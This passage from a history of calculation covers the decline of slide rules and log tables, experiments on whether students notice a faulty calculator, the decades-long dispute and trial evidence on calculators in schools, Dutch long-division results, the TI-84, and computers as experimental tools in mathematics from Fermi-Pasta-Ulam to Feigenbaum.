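Losing the slide rule itself mattered little, because a calculator multiplies faster and to more digits, and needs less training. The International Slide Rule Museum points out that a slide rule can work for a century while batteries corrode, but this matters more to surveyors in remote places than to most people. The museum is more concerned that a generation without slide rules would lose its feeling for numbers, and it lends slide rules to schools for that reason. It gives no evidence for this loss and is not a neutral source, but the loss is plausible because slide rule users had to estimate the size of every answer.

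Tables of logarithms fell out of use at about the same time as slide rules. The Museum of the History of Science in Oxford describes both as "suddenly obsolete" in *Pocket Calculator*. The change was less sudden for some people because scientific calculators were expensive. A reader of *A Craving for Calculation* who studied electrical engineering at Ohio State University in the early 1970s could not afford an HP-35 and still carried a small book of tables. A reader of Fortnow's post on the Computational Complexity blog writes that Indian high schools do not allow calculators and that pupils there probably still use log books.

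Using tables required the skill of interpolation, which means estimating a value between two printed ones. A four-figure table might give the logarithm of 2.34 as 0.3692 and that of 2.35 as 0.3711. To find the logarithm of 2.346, the user adds six tenths of the 0.0019 gap to 0.3692, which gives 0.3703, correct to four figures. The method works because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. Calculus rests on the same idea, and Prony's planners used it to fill in the logarithms of prime numbers. But a student can learn the idea from a graph in an afternoon, without looking up hundreds of logarithms.

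Fortnow believes his generation was the last to learn square roots by hand. The school method finds the root one digit at a time. For the square root of 1,156, the pupil splits the number into pairs of digits, 11 and 56. The largest square that fits into 11 is 9, so the first digit is 3, with a remainder of 2. Bringing down the next pair gives 256. The pupil doubles the 3 to get 6, then looks for the largest digit that can be written after the 6 and multiplied by the resulting number without exceeding 256. That digit is 4, since 64 × 4 is exactly 256, so the root is 34.

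The longhand method for square roots rests on algebra, since (10a + b)² equals 100a² plus (20a + b) × b. A pupil could follow the steps for years without noticing that, so in this history it counts as a routine task. Here too, the part of the skill that people might want again is easy to rebuild, because a person without a calculator can work out a root from its definition. To find the square root of 1,156, suppose the first guess is 30. Dividing 1,156 by 30 gives 38.5, so the root must lie between 30 and 38.5, and their average is 34.3. Doing the same again with 34.3 gives 34.0.

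Long sums on paper are a less clear case, because some people still needed to understand them after they stopped doing them for a living. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic*, written while calculators were spreading, remarks that a bank clerk who insisted on adding long columns the way schools taught would soon be looking for other work. It proposed teaching estimation, which had become more useful as exact arithmetic by hand became less useful. Jerry Merryman, who designed the logic of the Texas Instruments prototype, said in a talk reported by the Mathematical Association of America (2007) that today's students "maybe are not so great at computing numbers on the back of ...", but that calculators had extended their "reach and grasp" of mathematics. Whether that is true in classrooms is disputed.

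### Checking skill

Estimating the size of an answer, unlike the other skills on the list, did not become less useful when the calculator arrived. Someone who means to multiply 2.3 by 34 gets 782 if they leave out the decimal point and 36.3 if they press the plus key by mistake. A rough estimate of 70 exposes both errors. Slide rule users had to make such an estimate to get an answer at all, but calculator users can skip it and notice no difference until something goes wrong.

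Psychologists have tried to measure how often people notice a calculator's mistakes by giving them one that sometimes shows false answers. Reys and colleagues did this in a project on estimation that ended in 1984, and Glasgow and Reys did it with college students in 1998 to study what they called the authority of the calculator. Both studies examined how far people who are good with numbers will defer to the machine. LaCour and colleagues, whose grandmother problem appeared at the start of this history, ran the most detailed experiments.

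Their first study had 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, who believed they were trying out a tutoring program. The students answered six arithmetic problems with an on-screen calculator. For half the students, the calculator added 15 per cent to the answers to the third and fifth problems, and for the rest it worked correctly. Some students saw the problems as bare sums and others as short stories. The researchers also delayed the answer by four seconds for some students, hoping they would estimate it while they waited. Everyone also took a 28-question numeracy test.

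Hardly anyone with a working calculator retyped these calculations, so retyping was a fair sign of doubt. Few students doubted the faulty calculator's answers, which were 60 instead of 52 for 1994 − 1942 and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12. The last digits rule out 60, since 4 minus 2 is 2. Neither the stories nor the delay made a detectable difference. Each extra point on the numeracy test raised the odds of reacting by about 20%. At the end, only 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator mentioned suspecting it.

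The researchers then looked for an error large enough for students to notice. In pilot tests with 61 students they tried adding 30, 60, 90 and 120 per cent, and only 120 per cent made a substantial difference. Their second study, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, used that figure and added two problems in which the false answer broke a rule of arithmetic. The third study repeated this with 122 students, who were told that 12 of the best performers would receive a five-dollar gift card.

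| Problem | Correct answer | Study 1: 15% added | Study 2: 120% added | Study 3: 120% added, gift cards offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7, shown as −63 | 63 | not included | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | 0.45 | not included | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

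The table shows how many students reacted, out of those who used the calculator for that problem. The gift cards did not significantly raise the share who reacted, so laziness is probably not the whole explanation. More numerate students again noticed more often in both studies.

The wording of the problem now mattered a great deal. In the second study, the odds of reacting were about eight times as high for students who read a story as for those who saw only symbols. In a comparison of all three studies, making the error larger had no significant effect by itself and worked only together with the stories. Many students caught the false 114 because it was a grandmother's age, and people know how old grandmothers can be. Fewer objected to a tuition fee of about $1,240 per credit hour, perhaps because they had a weaker idea of the right price. So many of them used knowledge of the world rather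 than a rough calculation.

Students also made mistakes when the calculator worked properly. LaCour and colleagues asked for the value of −5.25², which is negative because the minus sign applies after the squaring. In the second study, 7 of 120 students got it right, and most of the others multiplied correctly but gave a positive answer. Across the studies, roughly 15 per cent of the students did not know offhand how to find 15 per cent of 21, which they would need to know to work it out on a calculator.

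The loss of the slide rule does not explain these results well. Slide rule users had to place the decimal point themselves, a habit that catches answers ten times too big or too small. It would have missed an answer 15 per cent too high, and a careless user expecting something in the hundreds would also have accepted 1,240, which was 120 per cent too high. Slide rules were not used to subtract dates. The experiments mostly measured whether people happened to notice a wrong answer, whereas the slide rule made its users estimate deliberately.

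A larger problem is that all the students in the experiments grew up with calculators, so there is no comparison group from before calculators. LaCour and colleagues cite studies that found weaker numeracy among psychology undergraduates in 2002 than in 1992, and weaker arithmetic among young Canadian adults in 2005 than in 1993. But cheap calculators had been on sale for more than fifteen years when both comparisons began, so neither has a baseline from before calculators. People may also never have checked their answers much. LaCour and colleagues cite a study of sixth-graders for the finding that students almost never estimate before calculating, and that study dates from 1982, when calculators were still fairly new.

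The students may also have seemed more careless in the laboratory than they would be elsewhere. The Conversation published a comment pointing out that they lost nothing by being wrong, and might have checked a tax form or a loan application more thoroughly. It added that people have no particular reason to suspect a calculator. Real calculators almost never make arithmetical errors, and retyping the sum usually corrects a user's typing mistake. In these experiments, retyping the sum gave the same false answer, so students who checked this way had more reason to believe it.

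LaCour and colleagues suggest giving a similar test to adults of many ages to see whether older people are more suspicious. Such a study could include people who left school before 1971. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of using slide rules and log tables from the effect of fifty more years of everyday arithmetic, such as paying bills.

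## Calculators in schools: the dispute and the evidence

In the mid-1970s hardly any schoolchildren had grown up with calculators, and teachers had to decide whether future pupils should. The dispute that followed lasted more than thirty years. It led researchers to compare children who learned with calculators and children who learned without them, which LaCour and colleagues could not do.

### The dispute

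American schools had just argued over New Math, a 1960s reform that taught children about sets and logic and gave less time to sums. By the early 1970s they had largely returned to practising basic skills. Everill writes that the calculator reopened the argument, because reformers could now point to a machine that did the sums.

Most teachers were wary at first. According to an article in Scientific American, 72 per cent of respondents to a mid-1970s survey by the magazine Mathematics Teacher opposed giving calculators to seventh graders, who are 12 or 13 years old. The respondents were mainly teachers and mathematicians. One professor asked what students would do when the battery ran out. But calculators were getting cheaper, and schools could not keep them away from children. In 1976 a school administrator in Princeton warned against ignoring the question "because the kid has them anyway".

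The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American association in the field, took the reformers' side early. It encouraged the use of calculators in classrooms in 1974, when very few classrooms had one, according to Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*. In its *Agenda for Action* of 1980, it asked schools to take full advantage of calculators and computers in every grade. In its *Standards* of 1989, it went further and called for more attention to calculators and mental arithmetic and less to paper-and-pencil calculation, particularly long division, according to Fagginger Auer (2016), in *Solving multiplication and division problems*.

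The Los Angeles Times article *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* (1987) describes the kind of lesson the reformers had in mind. In a fourth-grade class in Santa Ana, California, groups of nine- and ten-year-olds pretended to order a meal at Denny's with $25. They added up the prices on calculators, worked out the tax and tip, and took off a sundae if they had overspent. One group spent $24.78. When a teacher asked how much change they would get, a pupil suggested two dimes, close to the correct 22 cents. The class teacher thought that with pencil and paper the children would have got stuck on the adding and missed the point of the exercise.

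The reformers' best argument was that less drill in arithmetic would free time for other mathematics. David Pagni, an education professor in California, said that a school could easily spend six weeks of one year on a single operation such as division. Cutting some of the long division would free four of those weeks for logic or statistics. Lynn Arthur Steen, president of the Mathematical Association of America, said that schools spent much of their energy teaching children to do what machines did better.

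John Saxon, who published back-to-basics textbooks, made the best argument against early calculator use. He said that children who get a calculator too early treat it as "a magic box" and resist the dull practice that gives them a sense of number. He could work out three quarters of any given number because he had practiced such calculations repeatedly. He wanted pupils to wait for calculators until high school, or perhaps junior high. Saxon had a financial interest in drill, but his argument deserves more weight than the one about batteries. The number sense he described is close to the skill of checking answers, and the more numerate students in LaCour's experiments caught more false answers.

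Reformers wanted number sense too, and some credited the calculator with reviving lessons in estimation. The two sides disagreed about whether children could acquire number sense with much less drill. Researchers could test that question, but in the United States it also became political. Republicans mostly took up the back-to-basics cause, and people associated reform with the Democrats.

Teachers adopted calculators more slowly than one would expect from either side's speeches. In 1982 fewer than 20 per cent of American elementary teachers and fewer than 36 per cent of high school teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons. Five years later Marilyn Suydam, an education professor who ran a national information centre on calculators, estimated the figure for elementary classes at between 20 and 50 per cent.

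England followed a similar course. *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* (Foxman and Duffin, 1997) traces it from the first school projects in Durham in 1973. In 1982 a government inquiry under William Cockcroft recommended that examination boards let every pupil use a calculator by 1985. It thought low-attaining pupils should use one for all but the simplest sums. By the late 1990s officials had begun to withdraw calculators from some papers in national tests, and from 2014 ministers banned them from the mathematics tests that children take at 11.

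That ban fits Saxon's view that basics should come before machines. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* (2018) addresses whether ministers were right by comparing calculators to dictionaries, which pupils do not take into spelling tests but should still know how to use. The foundation, an English charity that funds research on teaching, had just published a review that favoured calculators in lessons. By this reasoning, a school can teach with calculators and still test without them.

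### Combining the trials

Researchers began trials almost as soon as calculators were cheap enough. A typical trial compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who studied the same material without them. When Suydam reviewed the first 24 studies in 1976, she found most of them badly designed, with few pupils and short courses. By 1982 she had 75 studies of achievement under ordinary teaching. In 79 per cent of them, pupils who used calculators scored at least as high as those who did not.

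Counting studies in this way makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, and Suydam counted such a trial as favorable to calculators. Other reviewers who counted studies reached different conclusions. One, Neubauer, reviewed 14 documents in 1982 and advised against any use of calculators in elementary schools.

Meta-analysis is a better method because it averages the effect sizes from all the trials, which can reveal a small harm even when individual trials report "no significant difference". In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), Hembree applied it to 79 reports on calculators, which gave 529 effect sizes. He published the results in 1986 with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in what became the standard reference in the dispute. Most of the reports were doctoral dissertations, which probably reduced bias, because students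 have to write up a dissertation even when they find no effect, whereas journals tend to prefer striking results.

Hembree sorted the results by whether the pupils taught with calculators could use them in the final test. Suppose two classes study multiplication for two months, one of them with calculators. If that class keeps its calculators for the test, it will probably score higher, but partly because of the machines. If everyone works on paper, the test measures what the pupils themselves have learned. Only a paper test can detect skill loss, a decline in what people can do unaided. A test with calculators measures how well pupils perform with the tool, which also matters because adults have calculators and an employer may care only about what they can do with one.

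*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), the review behind the foundation's advice, compares Hembree's results with those of Aimee Ellington's update. Positive numbers mean that the pupils who learned with calculators did better.

| What the researchers measured | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without calculators | 0.14 | −0.02 |
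| The same, Grade 4 only | −0.15 | no separate figure |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 | 0.20 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.14 means that the average pupil who learned with a calculator did better on paper than about 55 per cent of the pupils who learned without one. With a calculator in the test, that figure rises to about 74 per cent, but this does not prove that calculators teach arithmetic, because the machine was there to help. The evidence on skill loss is in the first row, which shows a small gain in the older trials and no difference in the newer ones.

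Hembree found an exception in Grade 4, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. The average pupil who used a calculator did better than only about 44 per cent of those who did not. This may be because American children in Grade 4, aged nine or ten, are usually still learning to multiply and divide large numbers on paper. But the result comes from only seven studies, and when many grades are compared, one may turn out negative by chance. In the newer trials, calculators neither helped nor hindered the paper skills of average pupils up to Grade 8.

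International data are consistent with Hembree's exception. Hodgen analysed the 2007 results of TIMSS, a study that tests schoolchildren in dozens of countries. Pupils the same age as Hembree's fourth graders scored lower in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in those that restricted or banned it. Among pupils four years older, the pattern reversed. This is weaker evidence than a trial because countries differ in many other ways, but Hodgen and colleagues considered it strong enough to advise against daily calculator use in primary schools.

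Ellington collected every study she could find from 1984 to June 2000. Her dissertation combined 53 of them, with 307 effect sizes, and the version she published in 2003 added one more study. When pupils took the tests without calculators, she found improved pencil-and-paper skills among low-ability pupils of all ages and high school students of average ability, and no difference for the rest. In Hembree's older trials, low-ability pupils had shown no gain in these skills.

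Her update is not a straightforward replication of the earlier result with new children. Of the 54 studies, 22 used graphing calculators, which can draw curves and are used mostly by older pupils. Dessart supervised her dissertation, and she followed Hembree's method closely. Hodgen and colleagues relied mainly on these two closely related analyses when they rated the evidence on calculators as "high".

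Ellington also tried to find out whether pupils kept what they had learned and whether they could apply it in other subjects. Her results on retention were not statistically significant because too few researchers had tested pupils again after a delay, and she had too little data on other subjects to analyse.

### What happened when schools changed the course

Most of these trials added calculators to the ordinary course, so pupils with and without them still learned long division from a teacher. The trials therefore tested whether calculators do harm when drill continues, but not Pagni's proposal to cut the drill.

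The closest test of such a change began in England in 1986, when Hilary Shuard, a specialist in primary school mathematics, directed a project called the Calculator-Aware Number curriculum (CAN). Children in the project had calculators to explore from the age of six, and their teachers taught mental arithmetic instead of the standard written methods. The children often broke numbers into convenient parts, so a child might work out 12 × 15 by adding 10 × 15 and 2 × 15. Many met decimals and negative numbers years earlier than usual because these appeared on the calculator display.

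Kenneth Ruthven later compared older primary pupils from CAN schools with pupils from other schools. The CAN pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent at it, used calculators less often and did more in their heads. Ruthven thought the teaching explained this. CAN schools had encouraged children to develop their own mental methods and to decide when a calculator was worth using. In the other schools, "quickfire" mental arithmetic had taught children to answer quickly or give up.

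A similar Australian project from 1990 to 1994 included comparison classes without calculators and produced much the same results. These projects are the reformers' best evidence, since they show that children can learn arithmetic well without the standard written methods. But the schools had agreed to take part, and their teachers got training and support that teachers elsewhere did not. Janet Duffin, who evaluated CAN, wrote with Derek Foxman that the projects worked because the teachers changed their whole style of teaching. Publishing the findings and expecting other schools to copy them would not be enough.

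All the trials share further limits. Most researchers tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and many of the courses were short, whereas people who stop practising a skill may take years to lose it. The comparison pupils probably had access to calculators too. Ellington writes that virtually every home had one within a few years of 1974, so a class that did without them at school could still use them for homework. Most importantly, the trials compare classes within a country, so they cannot show what happens to arithmetic when a whole society has calculators. Researchers have no second society without calculators to compare it with.

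### Long-run scores and Dutch division

National test scores give more direct evidence on that question, although they cannot isolate the calculator's effect. Many more British schools acquired calculators between 1982 and 1987. National surveys found that number scores fell over the same years, while scores in topics such as probability and statistics rose. Foxman and Duffin warn against blaming calculators for the fall. English number scores were already low in 1981, before calculators were common in schools. Surveys also showed that the pupils who scored highest in number tended to have the most experience with calculators, perhaps because richer families bought more of them.

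Comparisons between countries do little to settle the dispute. In a 1991 study, Korea and Switzerland kept calculators out of classrooms until late in secondary school and did well, while England and the United States allowed them freely and had low scores on number questions. But France and the Soviet Union did well without a ban.

The most detailed record comes from the Netherlands. The national testing institute gave comparable tests to large samples of pupils at the end of primary school, aged about 12, in 1987, 1992, 1997, 2004 and 2011. During this period Dutch schools adopted a reform known as realistic mathematics education, which starts from children's own methods and everyday problems. Fagginger Auer traces the reform to an international movement that played down standard written methods because computers and calculators had arrived. By 2002 all the primary mathematics textbooks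 that publishers sold followed the reform.

Between 1987 and 2004 pupils became much better at estimating and at general understanding of numbers, and somewhat better at percentages and mental addition. But their scores in multiplying and dividing large numbers, with paper allowed, fell by more than one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in 2004 would have scored below about 84 per cent of the pupils of 1987. The share of pupils who reached the level that a panel of experts considered sufficient in these two operations fell from about half in 1997 to 12 per cent in 2004. The panel had wanted 70 to 75 per cent to reach it.

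To find out why, Hickendorff (2011), in *Explanatory latent variable modeling of mathematical ability in primary school*, used the answer booklets of 1,618 pupils to examine how each had tackled the division problems. Four problems appeared in both 1997 and 2004. She printed close equivalents of some problems because the testing institute planned to reuse the originals.

| Problem | Correct in 1997 | Correct in 2004 |
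|---|---|---|
| 872 ÷ 4 | 75% | 55% |
| 1,536 ÷ 16 | 53% | 36% |
| 736 ÷ 32 | 71% | 52% |
| 9,157 ÷ 14 | 44% | 29% |

The pupils had two written methods. To work out 432 ÷ 12 by traditional long division, a pupil finds that 12 goes into 43 three times, writes down 3, puts the remainder of 7 in front of the final 2 to make 72, and finds that 12 goes into 72 six times, which gives 36. The pupil can get the right answer without knowing that the 43 stands for 430. In the reformers' method, often called chunking, the pupil subtracts convenient multiples of 12. A pupil might take away 240 (20 twelves), then 120 (10 twelves), then 72 (6 twelves), and add 20, 10 and 6 to get 36. This takes longer, but the pupil can see what each number means.

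Reformers had hoped that chunking would replace long division. The share of pupils who mainly used long division fell from 43 per cent in 1997 to 17 per cent in 2004, but the share who mainly used chunking rose only from 27 to 31 per cent. The share who usually wrote down only an answer rose from 16 to 36 per cent, even though the examiners told pupils more explicitly in 2004 than in 1997 that they could use the blank space for their working. Boys accounted for most of the change. By 2004 about half of the boys and about a quarter of the girls usually wrote down no working.

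In the 2011 test, pupils who wrote no working got 22 per cent of the division problems right, against more than 60 per cent for those who used long division or chunking in its standard form. The two written methods were about equally accurate overall, although pupils of middling ability did better with long division. Weaker pupils were the most likely to write nothing, so the gap between written and unwritten work partly reflects ability. A later experiment by Hickendorff and colleagues controlled for this by having pupils who had chosen to do one division in their heads write out their working on a similar one. Their chance of a correct answer rose by an average of 16 percentage points.

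This skill loss is odd because paper is itself an outside aid. The Dutch pupils did worse partly because they calculated in their heads when they could have written out the steps. The disappearance of long division doesn't explain the whole decline, because pupils also made more mistakes with every method in 2004 than in 1997. Hickendorff could not say why.

Supporters of the reform disputed the finding. In *Large-Scale Assessment of Change in Student Achievement* (2009), Van den Heuvel-Panhuizen, Robitzsch and colleagues questioned whether the tests measured written division properly and whether the two years were comparable. They argued that schools had traded some written arithmetic for estimation and number sense, as the reform intended, and pointed out that pupils tested halfway through the school year in 2004 had done better than those tested at the end. One of these critics, Adri Treffers,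 had introduced the chunking method.

Hickendorff, Heiser and colleagues replied that a fair comparison has to use the same time of year, because Dutch pupils often revise mathematics for an important test in February. Scores on all four shared problems had fallen by 15 to 20 points. They accepted that pupils' mix of skills had changed, but the government still required children to master these calculations, and mental multiplication and division had not improved to make up for the loss. Hickendorff and colleagues have the stronger case on the facts of the decline. Whether the change in skills was worthwhile depends on how much 12-year-olds need to be able to do calculations such as 9,157 divided by 14.

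Marian Hickendorff said in Leiden University's *Do children really do so poorly in maths?* (2026) that Dutch primary pupils had performed at a largely stable level for about 20 years. In TIMSS, 98 per cent of them reach the most basic level, which very few countries match. However, their performance in written multiplication and division had not recovered by 2011.

The Dutch data do not measure how often the children used calculators. The link is that calculators changed the curriculum. Curriculum designers decided that long division mattered less because machines could do it, and fewer teachers then taught it. In 2004, 41 per cent of teachers said they still taught the traditional method, although none of the textbooks included it, and pupils whose teachers did not teach it almost never used it. This was never-skilling (not learning a skill in the first place) rather than forgetting. Trials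 that gave calculators to children who were still learning long division could not have detected this effect.

### The calculator that schools settled on

In the United States, the two sides gradually settled on a compromise, and Texas Instruments sold a calculator that reflected it. When the NCTM revised its standards in 2000, it recommended both basic skills and calculator use but left individual teachers to combine them, and many did not know how. Teachers had been asking since the 1970s for training in when to allow calculators and how to justify the decision to parents.

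Hewlett-Packard and Casio made graphing calculators before Texas Instruments did, but Everill, drawing on Keith Houston's book *Empire of the Sum* (2023), describes how Texas Instruments won the market by working with teachers and textbook companies on lesson plans and training. The company learned that teachers did not want a more powerful machine every few years, because they would have had to rewrite their lessons each time and because the long dispute over basic skills had convinced them that a classroom machine should not do too much. The TI-84 Plus, which appeared in 2004, drew graphs and did the calculations that a high school course needed. It could not connect to the internet, so examiners could allow it in tests.

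Everill argues that this outcome was not inevitable, and that people who cite the calculator in defence of classroom AI are considering only a technology that succeeded. Economists call a technology path dependent when early choices and accidents, rather than its merits, largely decide whether it becomes standard. In her account, the TI-84 became standard because one company responded to what teachers were asking for during a political argument about basics. If the company or the argument had been different, American classrooms might have adopted another machine, or none.

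This can't be tested directly, but other countries provide some support. The Japanese company Canon released one of the first electronic hand-held calculators in 1970, and a Swiss firm patented the liquid crystal display the same year. Foxman and Duffin remark that more than 25 years later neither country's schools used calculators much. Japan had the same machines as the United States but chose to keep them out of classrooms until late in secondary school.

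Orbach and Orbach, writing for the economics publication ProMarket, give a less flattering account of the TI-84. They say Texas Instruments worked with reformers to get its products into schools and built an entrenched monopoly that has kept the price high and innovation low for twenty years. Both accounts can be true, because teachers who wanted a machine that stayed the same gave the company a reason not to improve it and little reason to cut the price.

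Everill wrote in 2025 that the machine had not changed since 2004. *Texas Instruments Launches TI-84 Evo Graphing Calculator* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the company released the TI-84 Evo in April 2026, with a processor three times as fast and more room for graphs. The new model is approved for the main American college entrance exams and still has no Wi-Fi. According to TrendWatching, the company is marketing the lack of Wi-Fi as an advantage over free graphing apps, which pupils run on devices that also hold their games and social media. In *Calculating Success*, an EdWeek Research Center survey of 690 American high school teachers and secondary school administrators in early 2025, 91 per cent of the teachers said they used hand-held calculators in their lessons. Texas Instruments paid for the survey.

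## Computers as telescopes for mathematics, from the 1950s to the 2010s

The school trials measured how calculators affected arithmetic that people could already do. Researchers wanted to use easy calculation to see things that nobody had worked out before. Cordasco and the Scientific American essayist both expect machines to lead people to harder and more interesting problems. Mathematics is a good test of that claim, because many mathematicians have described in detail what they had a machine calculate, what it produced and how they used the results.

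### Wilf's analogy

Herbert Wilf, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, made the best-known comparison in an essay of about 2004, *Mathematics: An Experimental Science*. He wrote that a pure mathematician uses a computer much as a theoretical astronomer uses a telescope, to see "what's out there". Research with this instrument follows a sequence of steps:

1. The mathematician wonders what some situation looks like in detail.
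2. A computer works out a selection of small cases.
3. The mathematician studies the output and tries to see a pattern.
4. The mathematician tries to prove that the pattern always holds, since it may be a mirage.

Wilf qualified the telescope analogy by noting that neither instrument can explain what it shows. Galileo saw points of light change places beside Jupiter from night to night, and he had to work out for himself that they were moons. In the terms of the jobs debate, Wilf's computer substitutes for people in step 2 and complements them in steps 3 and 4, because it gives them more to explain.

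Mathematicians followed the same steps long before they had machines. As a boy in 1792 or 1793, Carl Friedrich Gauss studied how the prime numbers thin out and concluded that near a large number t about one number in log t is prime, where log t is the natural logarithm, with base about 2.718. Near a million, that means about one number in 14. Nobody proved him right until 1896.

*The Computer as Crucible* (Borwein and Devlin, 2008) defines experimental mathematics as running computations to look for patterns, identify particular numbers and gather evidence for mathematical claims. By that definition, Gauss was already doing experimental mathematics without a computer. Borwein and Devlin think the real novelty is that mathematicians now publish their experiments, which earlier generations left in private notebooks.

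Many mathematicians resisted at first. Bailey and Borwein (2005) recall in *Experimental Mathematics* that the view that "real mathematicians don't compute" was common when they began their careers. In the late 1980s the American Mathematical Society thought its members were lagging behind other scientists and started a section on computers in its newsletter. It dropped the section in January 1995, when computing seemed too ordinary to need special treatment.

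### A list of every fraction

Wilf's best example began with a 1997 puzzle in the magazine *Quantum*. The task was to count the ways to write 90,316 as a sum of powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on), using each power at most twice. Wilf wrote b(n) for the number of ways to write any whole number n like this. For example, b(6) is 3, because 6 can be written as 4 + 2, 4 + 1 + 1 or 2 + 2 + 1 + 1.

Two rules make b(n) easy to calculate. An odd number such as 13 must use exactly one 1, since all the other powers are even. Removing the 1 leaves 12, and halving the remaining powers gives a sum for 6, so b(13) equals b(6). An even number such as 14 uses either no 1s or two. With no 1s, halving the powers gives a sum for 7, and with two 1s, removing them leaves 12 and halving gives a sum for 6. So b(14) equals b(7) plus b(6). By convention, b(0) is 1.

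A computer that applies these rules immediately gives the answer to the puzzle, 843. Wilf then looked at the whole sequence, as he recommends, and printed the first 96 values, which begin as follows. The last row shows each value divided by the next.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b(n) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
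| b(n) ÷ b(n + 1) | 1/1 | 1/2 | 2/1 | 1/3 | 3/2 | 2/3 | 3/1 | 1/4 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 5/2 | 2/5 |

One easily spotted pattern is that the value is 1 whenever n is one less than a power of 2, as at 3 and 7. A more important pattern is that neighbouring values never share a common factor. Later in the sequence, for example, 21 is next to 13, and 13 is next to 18. Wilf found this "totally unexpected", because b(n) is defined through addition, while common factors concern multiplication.

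Once he had noticed the pattern, the proof was short. Suppose some number p greater than 1 divides two neighbours, such as b(13) and b(14). By the rules, b(13) = b(6) and b(14) = b(6) + b(7), so p must also divide the earlier neighbours b(6) and b(7). The same argument works for any pair, so repeating it shows that p must divide b(0) and b(1). Both are 1, so no such p exists.

Wilf and his colleague Neil Calkin then asked whether every pair of numbers without a common factor appears somewhere as neighbours, and whether any pair appears twice. Each such pair appears exactly once, and running the rules backwards shows why. Starting from 3/5, repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger gives 3/2, then 1/2, then 1/1. Each subtraction undoes one of the two rules. The fraction 1/1 is at position 0 in the bottom row, so the rules put 1/2 at position 1, 3/2 at position 4 and 3/5 at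 position 9, which matches the table. Every fraction in lowest terms leads back to 1/1 by exactly one such route, so it has exactly one place in the row.

The bottom row therefore lists every positive fraction once, in lowest terms. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that such a list exists, but the usual way of making one produces repeats, such as 2/4 after 1/2, which have to be crossed out.

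The example fits the telescope analogy well, but the computer was less necessary than Wilf implies. The German mathematician Moritz Stern studied the same sequence in 1858 and proved the same facts about neighbouring values without a machine. A patient person can write out 96 values of b(n) in an hour. The computer made looking at the values so easy that Wilf did it for a magazine puzzle he had already solved.

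Wilf also wrote that he had chosen only successful examples, and that there were many more cases in which he could see no pattern. Nobody has counted how often step 3 fails.

### An early surprise at Los Alamos

Physicists were already using computers in this way in the 1950s. At Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam used the new MANIAC computer to simulate a chain of weights joined by springs. Mary Tsingou wrote the program. The springs' pull was not exactly proportional to their stretch. The researchers set the chain swinging in one slow wave and expected the energy to leak gradually into all the other possible waves, as heat spreads through a metal bar.

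Instead, the energy moved into a few other waves and then came back, until the chain was within a few per cent of where it had started. The group reported the result in 1955, after Fermi's death. Ten years later, Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal offered an explanation based on their finding, also made by computer, that certain waves can pass through one another and keep their shape. People calculating by hand would probably not have found the energy's return, because it took many thousands of time steps and everyone thought they knew the answer.

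### Feigenbaum's calculator

Twenty years later the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum, also at Los Alamos, made a discovery using an HP-65, a programmable pocket calculator from Hewlett-Packard.

Feigenbaum was studying the logistic map, a rule that biologists used as a simple model of animal populations. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, next year's is a × x × (1 − x), where a measures how fast the animals breed. Anyone can try the rule on a calculator by feeding each answer back in. If a is 2.8, the population settles at about 0.643. If a is 3.2, it ends up alternating between 0.513 and 0.799, a pattern that repeats every two years. If a is 3.5, the pattern repeats every four years, and for slightly larger values it repeats every 8, then every 16. Beyond about 3.57, most patterns never repeat, and the numbers jump around as if at random.

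Wolfram (2019), in *Mitchell Feigenbaum (1944–2019), 4.66920160910299067185320382…*, describes how Feigenbaum came to the problem. In July 1975, at a summer meeting in Aspen, the mathematician Steve Smale told him that someone had asked whether the point where the doublings end, about 3.56995, could be written in terms of constants such as π. Feigenbaum, who did not have his calculator with him, tried to answer by theory and failed. Back at Los Alamos in August, he programmed the HP-65 to find the values of a at which each doubling happens.

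| The repeat grows from | Value of a | Gap since the last doubling | Previous gap ÷ this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year to 2 | 3 | | |
| 2 years to 4 | 3.44949 | 0.44949 | |
| 4 years to 8 | 3.54409 | 0.09460 | 4.75 |
| 8 years to 16 | 3.56441 | 0.02032 | 4.66 |
| 16 years to 32 | 3.56876 | 0.00435 | 4.67 |

Each gap is between four and five times smaller than the one before, and the ratio approaches 4.669. This lets anyone predict the next doubling without calculating it directly. Dividing the gap of 0.02032 by 4.66 gives 0.00436, so the next doubling should come at about 3.56877. The true value is 3.56876.

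At first Feigenbaum used the ratio only to estimate the end point. In October he remembered a remark by his colleague Paul Stein that the doublings looked alike for any rule whose graph has a single hump. He tried a rule based on the sine function and got the same ratio, to the three digits his calculator could give. Gleick (1987), in *Chaos*, a popular history of the subject, notes that no theory then explained why two such different equations gave the same number.

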